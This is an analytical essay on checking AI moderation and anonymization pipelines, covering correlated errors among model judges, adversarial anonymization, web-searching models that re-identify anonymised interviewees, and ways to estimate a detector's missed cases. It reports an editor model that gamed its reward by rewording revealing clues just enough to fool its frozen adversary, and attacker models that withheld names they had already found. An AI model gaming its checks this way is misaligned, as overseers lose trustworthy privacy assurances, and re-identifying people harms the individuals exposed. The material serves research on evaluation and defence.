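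Similarity between models can also bias a re-check, because the checking model may favor answers from models like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, which could explain some of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

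Kim and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer. If safety judgements work the same way, a re-check by a model that resembles the editor will be more likely to pass the editor's failed edits. However, Goel and colleagues measured a correlation, and point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

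Written criteria don't reliably remove this preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models ranking answers to medical questions placed their own 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges did. Without the five written criteria, the gap was about the same, at 1.26. By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no clear preference when judges from two model families scored answers against a shared rubric. Ranking forces a judge to choose between answers of nearly equal quality, so it may show a slight preference that scoring would not.

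#### Nine judges and about two votes

If one different model isn't independent enough, an operator might try a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

> effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

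Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but an operator needs labelled examples to identify that member.

Using judges from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly. It averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

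### When every judge reads the same definition

In most of these studies, the judges also received the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a different kind of model makes different mistakes when the criteria stay the same. Two of the five judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, resemble classifiers and return only a probability for each permitted answer. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are language models that reason before they answer. All five applied identical criterion texts to material such as language learners' essays and chatbot replies.

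The researchers then picked out Jev's 84 most confident wrong ratings. The three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

This overlap limits what a second opinion can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that sends a case to a language model only when the first judge is unsure. With any of the three cheaper language models as the second judge, the system never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, though it often cut the cost by more than half.

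Jev and the language models mostly gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the criterion texts, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark. Shared training data, a general tendency to avoid top marks and disagreement among the raters could also explain the pattern, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

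Separating them requires changing one thing at a time. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) does half of this by giving the same models several definitions of unsafe content. Under one definition, every model made many more false alarms than misses on both datasets. Under two others, which depend on intent or actionable content, most errors on a set of online comments were misses, but most models still found the unsafe texts in the second dataset. A definition can therefore shift many models' errors in the same direction, but the size of the effect depends on the texts.

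The shop can try this without buying another model. It could take replies that have already passed and ask its current detector whether a customer would feel insulted by them, instead of whether they break the policy. If the detector now flags "you people never read the terms", the fault was in the policy. If the sarcastic compliment still passes, the model itself may be misreading it. It is safer to begin with this audit, because using the new question in the live re-check could restart the loop between the editor and the re-check.

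### Accuracy or independence

A designer often has to choose between a strong checker that resembles the first one and a weaker checker that differs from it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both sides of this choice. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 models from five families, and calculated how often two models accepted the same false claim. They call this *false agreement*. It follows the earlier formula for joint misses, with the covariance rewritten using the correlation between the two models' errors, ρ:

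> false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The error rates p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds.

Gorbett and colleagues obtained each model's judgment of a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true, and they used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. After they adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims, probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The first term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, and the second fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The errors of two probes were at least as correlated as those of two written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Probes therefore reduced false agreement by being more accurate, not by making the checks more independent.

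With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is far more informative than checking who made the models.

The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims while the models answered without examples. The models also judged fixed claims, whereas in a re-check one model judges what another has written, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated in that case.

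The shop can also use the formula to help choose a second detector to run on every reply alongside its current one, which misses 8% of unsafe replies. The miss rates and correlations below are invented.

| Second detector | Its own misses | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and fairly similar | 8% | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| Equally accurate and less similar | 8% | 0.2 | 2.1% |
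| More accurate and fairly similar | 4% | 0.3 | 1.9% |
| Weak but independent | 40% | 0 | 3.2% |

The independent detector is the worst choice here. It would beat the first option only if it missed fewer than about 36% of unsafe replies. Halving the miss rate helps slightly more than cutting the correlation by a third. The shop would still have to compare the candidates' false alarms.

#### Choosing models by how they write

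Measuring how correlated two models' mistakes are normally requires labelled mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this correlation from ordinary writing. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of two models compressed together. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. To remove the effect of length and character frequencies, they repeated the measurement with the bytes shuffled and adjusted for the result. They used the adjusted measurement to estimate how differently two models produce text.

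They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with a larger difference gave the same wrong answer less often, even after adjustments for accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22, and was statistically distinguishable from zero on only four benchmarks. The correlation shrank to −0.11 with one of two stronger measures of meaning.

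The practical gain was also small but may be worthwhile. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. When at least four of the five had to agree, the chosen groups mainly left more questions unanswered. That could still be useful in a moderation system that sends disagreements to a person. The method could give the shop a shortlist of models, but the shop would then have to test them on its own replies.

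### Evidence from safety judgements

The findings about developers, rising accuracy, probes and writing patterns come from exam questions, factual claims and similar tasks. None of those studies measured whether two moderation models miss the same unsafe text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured shared failures between safeguards but could not show that any pair failed independently.

Moderation models can behave differently even when given the same texts and instructions. Among the several that Hu (2026) tested in *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of acceptable texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of acceptable texts and missed 54% of harmful ones. These opposite tendencies aren't enough to make the two a good pair, because the overall rates are compatible with OLMo missing every harmful text that Llama misses, or none of them. Flagging every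 text that either model flags would also mean flagging at least 85% of acceptable texts.

Combining votes from several models has sometimes worked well for classifying harmful content. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) combined nine voters that differed in model, training method and training data. Their system came first in all four parts of a competition on harmful German tweets. But all the voters learned from the competition's labels, so the result wouldn't show a blind spot in those labels. In *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026), three models sorted 200 Facebook comments into categories such as hostility and sympathy. Their majority vote was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% to 87.5% for the individual models.

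Results in medicine are less encouraging. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that groups of three models were not consistently safer than their best member, and that all three often made the same high-risk error.

If models judging safety shared many mistakes that people don't make, they would agree with each other more than with people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found almost no such gap in judgements of models' reasoning. Two model judges gave the same rating 85.1% of the time, and a model and a person 84.7%. The sample had only 80 examples, and these are raw agreement rates, so a modest number of shared errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

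### Rules, people and other evidence

Some systems ask a person to review a case when their models disagree. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), for example, uses five models to label responses as harmful or not and sends every three-to-two split to manual review. This uses reviewers' time sensibly, but they never see a mistake that all five models make. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

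Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labelled examples. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the check could only establish that at least 2% to 11% was. It missed the other errors because models can be consistently wrong. It would probably miss the shop detectors' error too, since they would agree that the contemptuous sentence follows the policy and deny that the sentence breaks it.

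A checker that works differently may add more than another general-purpose model. A friendly tone won't affect a rule that searches for phone numbers, although the rule will miss a number spelled out in words. Another option is to train a separate model to predict when a detector is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports that one such method was 14.4 percentage points more accurate than always trusting Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model. With the more accurate GPT-OSS as the detector, the gain was only 1.2 points.

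People appear to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, and their votes come from the same pool that set the correct answers, so it may not apply to a real review team. Reviewers who strictly follow the shop's policy would also miss polite contempt, so at least some of them should judge replies without using the policy.

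Evidence from outside the text can settle questions that adding more readers can't. On a test of Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from agreement among models. Similarly, the shop's refund records could show that a reply gives a customer the wrong reason for a refusal, even if every model that reads the reply rates it as plausible.

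## What personal-data removal shows about outside testing

Whether a sentence is contemptuous is partly a matter of opinion, but the town a person lives in is a fact. Anyone can test whether an editor has removed that fact from a text by giving the edited version to a reader who doesn't know the answer and asking where the writer lives. If the reader works it out from the text, the edit has failed, even if the pipeline's own detector found nothing wrong. Researchers usually use a language model as the reader and call it an *adversary* or attacker.

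A right answer in this test can be a lucky guess, and a wrong one proves only that this particular reader failed. But the test lets researchers measure how often an edit that passes its own pipeline's checks still fails when an outsider tests it, which is hard to measure for contempt.

### Clues that no entity list covers

Suppose the shop wants to publish some of its customer chats, and one of them contains this message:

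> Dana Ortiz told me these boots would survive our Viking fire festival. I'm the island's only blacksmith, and they melted in a week.

Suppose a shop removes personal data from a text that mentions Dana Ortiz, a blacksmith, and an island festival. The shop's detector looks for names, phone numbers and addresses. Its masker, like Presidio's anonymizer, changes only what the detector marks, so it replaces "Dana Ortiz" with a tag and leaves the rest unchanged. A re-check with the same list finds nothing left to remove. But a reader who recognises the festival can guess the island, and the job then identifies one person. Adding occupations to the list would hide "blacksmith" but not the festival.

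*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a real online comment in which someone wrote about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, so a detector of place names does not flag it. But the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

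Counting the marked passages can mislead too. Staab and colleagues give the example of a writer who mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A detector that finds only one of these statements has a recall of 50%, but the statement it misses is enough to work out the writer's age.

### Adversarial anonymization

In *adversarial anonymization*, Staab and colleagues replaced the list of entity types with a model's inferences. The designer chooses which attributes to protect, such as age, sex, location and occupation. One model reads the text and tries to infer each of them. A second model receives the text and those inferences, then removes or blurs the clues behind them. The first model tries again on the new version, and the cycle repeats until that model can infer nothing more or the process reaches its limit on rounds. Neither model sees the earlier versions, so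 each attempt uses only what an outsider would have.

In one example, the editor removed direct references to the writer's sex in the first round. In the second, the adversary inferred the writer's sex from subtler wording, and the editor changed that wording too. Across all the tests, three rounds reduced the share of attributes that the adversary inferred correctly from 66.3% to 45.3%. This improves on masking, but the adversary could still infer nearly half of the attributes.

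The method uses the same adversary to detect personal data and to recheck the edited text, so the adversary's final result is a poor measure of how much an outsider could infer.

It also produces false alarms. A small model may "infer" details that the text doesn't support, and the editor then cuts harmless material to hide them. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call these *ghost leaks*. They added an arbitrator that passes on only the inferences it rates as valid. It runs on the same small model as the adversary and the editor, but checking an inference is easier than producing one.

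The outside test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model than the Llama3-8B that filled all three roles. The arbitrator raised the usefulness of 525 synthetic Reddit conversations from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of attributes that DeepSeek inferred rose only slightly, from 19.5% to 21.3%. On real posts about health, the arbitrator improved both usefulness and privacy. People who reviewed 200 of its decisions found that it kept 95% of the genuine leaks, but about 42% of the reported leaks it accepted were false alarms. A second opinion from the same model can therefore help if the model is asked a narrower question.

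### GRASP: one model in three roles

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) train a single small model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge whether it is still useful. They want to keep private text on the user's own computer, where running several large models is impractical.

The model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, first learns from examples of adversarial anonymization by GPT-4o. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh then freeze one copy to act as adversary and judge. Another copy writes eight versions of each text and learns from the frozen copy's scores. The privacy part of the score is:

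> privacy reward = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence in those guesses)

If the adversary makes confident guesses about two of eight attributes, with an average confidence of 0.8, the privacy reward is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585. Privacy makes up 90% of the total reward and usefulness 10%. A rewrite that loses too much meaning, or that is less than half or more than twice the original length, gets a fixed penalty instead.

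The formula counts every confident guess, right or wrong. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also tried a version that penalised only correct guesses, and the editor learned to exploit it by keeping the revealing clue and rewording it just enough for the frozen adversary to guess wrong. They report that GLM-5, a stronger model that took no part in the training, could still use the reworded clues. On the harder of two test sets, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the attributes after this version's edits, compared with 37.7% after the standard version's. The version that penalised only correct guesses also preserved more of the text, so lighter editing may explain part of the gap.

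GRASP holds up fairly well when tested by outside models. On the main test set, GLM-5 inferred 62.0% of the attributes from the original texts and 26.0% after the round of editing with the best balance of privacy and usefulness. The most private round lowered this to 19.5%, but the score for preserved meaning fell to 0.42 out of 1. GRASP also did better than SEAL, an earlier small model trained only on a larger model's examples, with all three outside judges: GLM-5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

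Two details weaken these results. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh used GLM-5's scores to pick the best rounds, whereas a user would have only the small model's own assessment of when to stop. The average also doesn't show that place of birth became easier to infer. GLM-5's accuracy on it rose from 32% to 50%, though probably on few examples.

### Masking and rewriting under four adversaries

The result of a test that uses an outside adversary may depend on which adversary the researchers choose. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* by testing the same edited texts in different ways.

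The texts were 1,249 patient descriptions from a set of medical exam questions (MedQA), 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (TAB) and 281 synthetic social-media posts (SynthPAI). Other software had already removed names and similar identifiers, but words such as "he", "wife" or "lawyer" could still reveal a person's sex, relationships or occupation.

Their editor, SACC, finds these words with fixed lists and a grammatical parser. One version masks every selected word. The other rewrites the same words where it can, for example by changing "he" to "they", and masks the rest. Because both versions edit the same words, comparing them isolates the effect of rewriting words instead of masking them.

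The adversary answers a multiple-choice question about one person. Duong and colleagues compare the probability it gives to the true answer after reading the text, p, with the probability it gives without any text, π:

> leakage = (p − π) ÷ (1 − π), or 0 if the result is negative

If the adversary gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.8 with it, the leakage is 0.6. The published scores are averages across groups and attributes.

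Duong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the *development adversary* while designing SACC. GPT-4o-mini had also produced the MedQA labels. They kept two *held-out adversaries*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, out of the tuning.

| Texts | Adversary | Before SACC | Masked | Rewritten | Advantage of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.842 | 0.659 | 0.636 | +0.024 |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.000 |
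| MedQA | Qwen3-30B | 0.771 | 0.553 | 0.544 | +0.009 |
| TAB | GPT-4o-mini | 0.556 | 0.446 | 0.423 | +0.022 |
| TAB | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.362 | 0.313 | 0.335 | −0.023 |
| TAB | Qwen3-30B | 0.518 | 0.454 | 0.414 | +0.042 |

The last column comes from paired comparisons, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two columns before it. SynthPAI is missing because SACC found nothing to rewrite there, so the two versions are identical.

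With the development adversary alone, rewriting looks more private than masking on both sets of texts. The same is true with Qwen, but with Llama there is no difference on MedQA, and masking looks more private on TAB. All the nonzero differences are statistically significant. The researchers later tried a fourth adversary, GPT-4.1-mini, on a sample of the entries. On TAB, masking looked more private by 0.101, more than four times the margin by which rewriting had led with the development adversary. Both of these adversaries are OpenAI models, so knowing the developer would not have helped predict their opposite results.

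These differences are small compared with the effect of editing at all. On MedQA, both versions of SACC reduced leakage by 0.16 to 0.23 under each of the three main adversaries. On TAB, the reduction under Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that SACC helps on patient descriptions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for rewriting over masking on court judgments. Duong and colleagues treat rewriting mainly as a way to keep more of the content.

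Complete reversals were also rare. Changing the adversary altered the verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons between texts, but reversed it in only five. In the other 119, a difference became statistically clear or stopped being clear. A second adversary will usually not change the ranking, but it may well show that the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed.

Masking and rewriting also depend on the same SACC word lists, so neither removes terms the lists don't cover. After rewriting, the text still helped GPT-4o-mini identify the sex of the patient or another person in 874 of 1,513 MedQA cases. Only 4% of those 874 texts still contained a listed word that SACC had left unchanged, while 32% contained an unlisted clinical term specific to one sex, such as a reference to pregnancy.

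### When a wrong guess looks like privacy

The leakage formula treats a wrong guess as perfect privacy. To show why this is a problem, Duong and colleagues built SWAP, an editor that replaces clues about sex with their opposites, so that "she" becomes "he" and "husband" becomes "wife". On the MedQA questions about sex, SWAP had a leakage score of 0.241 and masking 0.495, which made SWAP look like the most private of the eight sets of texts they compared. Simple accuracy has the same flaw, since the adversary guessed correctly 26% of the time with SWAP and 68% with masking.

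Then they told the adversary about the swap. The average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, although the texts hadn't changed. SWAP had put the information into a simple code. GRASP's editor learned a similar method when its training penalised only correct guesses.

A better measure for this case is how well the adversary's answers separate men from women, even if it mislabels both groups. SWAP fell to sixth of eight on that measure. Knowing the rules did not help the adversary against ordinary edits, which can't be reversed in this way. When the researchers described SACC's rules to the adversary, the leakage score for sex fell from 0.433 to 0.337.

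The adversary can also answer about the wrong person. In the court judgments, before any further editing, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 at telling men from women when asked about the first person named (0.5 is chance). It scored only 0.32 for everyone else, because it tended to answer with the first person's sex. An edit that raised that score towards 0.5 would look like a new leak, so the test needs checking before anyone uses it to rank editors.

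An editor tuned to one privacy measure can do badly on another. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an editor's instructions to improve its score on a chosen measure. For TAB, that measure was how many human-marked passages the editor masked, and for MedQA, it was how much the writing style changed. Neither measures whether a reader can infer someone's sex or occupation. In tests by Duong and colleagues, this system's leakage on TAB was about 0.60, compared with about 0.42 for SACC. On MedQA, it changed 52% of the characters, compared with 1.3% for SACC, yet its texts revealed more about people's sex than SACC's did.

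### Adversaries that can search the web

The adversaries described so far had only the text and what they had learned in training. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave interviews with scientists to widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

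*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares ways of editing on 53 of the 1,250 interviews. These 53 were chosen because an earlier attack had identified the interviewee or narrowed the possibilities to a small group, so the failure rates below are much higher than they would be for a typical interview.

AURA, a system for removing personal data, starts with eight standard attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth. In its fuller form, a model with web access adds any other details that could identify the person. AURA then uses adversarial anonymization to find the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements and chooses among them, putting privacy first.

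| Editing method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini-3-Flash | Research detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, wider list (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, wider list (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Adversarial anonymization does far better than Presidio here, but its adversary and editor work from the same eight attributes, so a detail outside those eight can survive every round. Widening the list roughly halved identifications by the two GPT models when GPT-4.1 did the editing. The gain was smaller with Qwen3.5-35B, where identifications fell from 3, 12 and 5 to 2, 7 and 2. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few interviews. GPT-5.4-mini still identified at least six people after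 every version of AURA.

Nobody has a full list of who gave the real interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore generated 822 synthetic ones from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best attackers named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. The researchers masked the named entities in a sample of interviews whose subjects attackers had already identified, and at least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3% of that sample. That figure combines the successes of several attackers, and everyone in the study had left public information online. Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 of the 1,250 real interviews, or 3.4%.

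Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy, but several reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and continued the attack. As with SWAP, the false information hid less than it seemed to.

A tester's refusal can also be misleading. When Wen and Li instructed the attackers to respect privacy, their accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the attacker had already found it in its search results. The edited text was no safer, so a refusal shouldn't count as a success for the editor.

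### Harms with no hidden fact

With some other harms, a tester can also try to recover what the editor removed. If an editor removes a step from dangerous instructions, a tester with the necessary expertise can see whether a model can work out the missing step from what remains, by comparing its answer with the original draft. The tester also has to check whether the model could supply the step without the edited text, just as Duong and colleagues measured what their adversary would guess without reading anything.

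When the shop's editor rewrites a contemptuous line such as "you people never read the terms", there is no removed fact for a tester to try to recover. So if judges disagree about whether the rewrite is still contemptuous, no answer key can settle it.

The shop can still borrow the method of changing the tester while keeping the edits fixed. If one outside judge rates rewritten replies above masked ones and another does the opposite, the shop doesn't yet have good evidence for either. It can also look for the moderation equivalent of SWAP, an edit that changes the judge's verdict but leaves the harm in place. An added apology may be one, so the shop can delete the apologies from a sample of replies that passed and submit them again. If the judge now rejects them, it had been passing contemptuous replies because of the apologies.

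## Measuring the detector without the editor

The shop can estimate its detector's false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged replies. It can't calculate recall that way, because the unsafe replies the detector missed are among the far more numerous unflagged ones, which nobody had a reason to read.

A detector can have high accuracy and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human raters had labeled toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was high because most comments were harmless and it left most of them alone. According to *Catching One in Five*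 (2026), studies of language-model judges have a similar weakness, because they usually report how closely a judge agrees with people and not what it misses.

The most direct remedy is to label every text in a test set. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts spent 90 hours marking errors in 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2. The best models of the time had very low recall on those errors, well below that of people, and a majority vote of several models didn't help. Labeling every response worked because more than 60% of them contained an error. In moderation, harm is usually much rarer, and 900 ordinary replies might contain only five unsafe ones.

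### Sampling what the detector passed

Suppose the shop has grown, and its chatbot wrote 1,000,000 replies last year. The detector flagged 5,000, and human reviewers confirmed that 4,000 of those were unsafe. The reviewers then read a random 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged replies and found 6 unsafe ones.

> estimated misses = (6 ÷ 3,000) × 995,000 = 1,990
>
> estimated recall = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 1,990) = 67%

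Six finds is a small number, and another random sample could easily have contained three or ten. The 95% interval for the miss rate among unflagged replies runs from about 0.07% to 0.44%, or from 730 to 4,330 misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 85%. (The detector's accuracy, meanwhile, is 99.7%.)

Narrowing that interval takes many more labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. By the same formula, the shop would need about 48,000 labels, sixteen times as many as it has, to narrow the interval for its recall to roughly 63% to 72%.

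Finding no unsafe replies is also informative, and more so in a larger sample. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random replies contain no unsafe one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if the shop had found none in its 3,000 replies, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, with fewer than about 1,000 misses and a recall of at least 80%. If it had found none in 300 replies, there could still be nearly 10,000 misses and a recall as low as 29%.

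### Who labels the sample

The labellers shouldn't know what the detector decided. Someone who knows that the detector passed a reply may read it less carefully, and each unsafe reply they miss as a result makes the detector's recall look better than it is. The shop can avoid this by removing the verdicts and shuffling flagged and unflagged replies together.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind audit of this kind. Two rounds of review by language models had agreed on the labels for 1,400 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. Two people independently reviewed each of 90 tasks sampled from these, without seeing the existing labels or the models' reports, and found two wrong labels.

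Labelling mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If the shop's labellers wrongly mark one acceptable reply in 1,000 as unsafe, about three of the six replies they marked will be mistakes, and the true recall will be closer to 80% than 67%. Having a second person check those six takes little time, but it won't catch unsafe replies that the first labeller passed, so a few of the passed replies need a second reading too.

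The recall estimate also depends on the labellers' instructions. Labellers who follow the shop's policy miss unsafe replies that it doesn't cover, so the shop could ask a second group to judge the same 3,000 replies without the policy. If the second group finds 12 unsafe replies instead of 6, estimated recall falls from 67% to 50%. That difference is a rough estimate of how much the policy leaves out, because the counts are small.

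### Looking harder where harm is likely

*Stratified sampling* gets more information from the same number of labels. A second classifier scores the unflagged texts and sorts them into bins, from least to most suspicious. People label a random sample from each bin, and the results count in proportion to the size of the bin:

> miss rate = sum over bins of (bin's share of unflagged texts × unsafe share of its sample)

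The weighting is essential when some bins are sampled more heavily than others. In the CyberGym audit, both wrong labels came from a group of 149 tasks, of which reviewers had sampled 25. The estimated error rate was (149 ÷ 1,400) × (2 ÷ 25), or 0.85%, whereas dividing the 2 errors by all 90 sampled tasks gives 2.2%.

Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a few texts in every bin first, then using the remaining labels in large bins with the most mixed results. In their simulation, the best choices reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor scoring model wastes labels but doesn't bias the result, because people make the final decision and every text has a known chance of selection.

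But a scoring model that shares the detector's blind spot will put the misses in the wrong group. Suppose the shop's scoring model sorts the 995,000 unflagged replies into 45,000 suspicious ones and 950,000 others, and people read 1,500 from each group. They find 60 unsafe replies in the suspicious group, which implies 1,800 misses, give or take about 450. They find none in the other group, but by the 3/n rule it could still contain up to 1,900 misses, more than the estimate for the suspicious group. If the scoring model has never learned to recognise polite contempt, the politely contemptuous replies will be in that second group.

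Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums. They estimated that moderation had removed about 10% of the attacks on r/politics and 84% on r/legaladvice. These estimates are upper limits, because the researchers counted every removed comment as an attack, and human moderators may have made many of the removals.

The published interval for r/legaladvice, 81% to 86%, looks too narrow. The prevalence estimate behind it implies only six attacks among 400 labelled comments. With six attacks in a simple random sample, the interval would be about 70% to 93%. Wei and colleagues estimate that stratifying reduced the number of labels needed on that forum by only about a third.

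### Estimating misses from two detectors

*Capture–recapture* promises an estimate without any reading of unflagged text. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, apply the idea to software inspection, with inspectors in place of traps and defects in place of animals:

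> N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ overlap

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each inspector found, the overlap is the number both found, and N is the estimated total.

The shop could use two detectors as its inspectors, with people confirming what they find. Suppose there are 6,000 unsafe replies, a total the shop doesn't know. The first detector finds 4,000 and the second finds 3,000. If their misses were independent, about 2,000 replies would be on both lists, and the formula would give the right total. But both detectors easily catch the blatant insults, so the overlap is 2,400, and the formula gives 4,000 × 3,000 ÷ 2,400 = 5,000.

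Together, the two detectors have found 4,600 different replies, so the shop concludes that 400 remain unfound. The real number is 1,400. The shop therefore estimates the first detector's recall at 80%, when it is actually 67%.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula in a way that makes the problem clear. Independence implies that:

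> found by neither = (only the first × only the second) ÷ both

With the shop's figures, the estimate is 1,600 × 600 ÷ 2,400 = 400 missing replies. The three known counts would be the same whether 400 or 1,400 replies were still missing, so they can't be used to check the assumption.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents, comparing the estimates with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the versions was accurate enough. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

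Adding more detectors may not help if they are all language models. All nine models that Kohli tested were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If nine moderation models shared errors in this way, they would all miss some of the same unsafe outputs.

A second source of a different kind can work much better. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from their logs. In the main experiment, outages hit two logs at the same time. The 95% interval from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of roughly 330 actions. Comparing the logs with the system's final state, which the outages didn't affect, gave an interval that contained the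 true number in 269 of the 277 runs.

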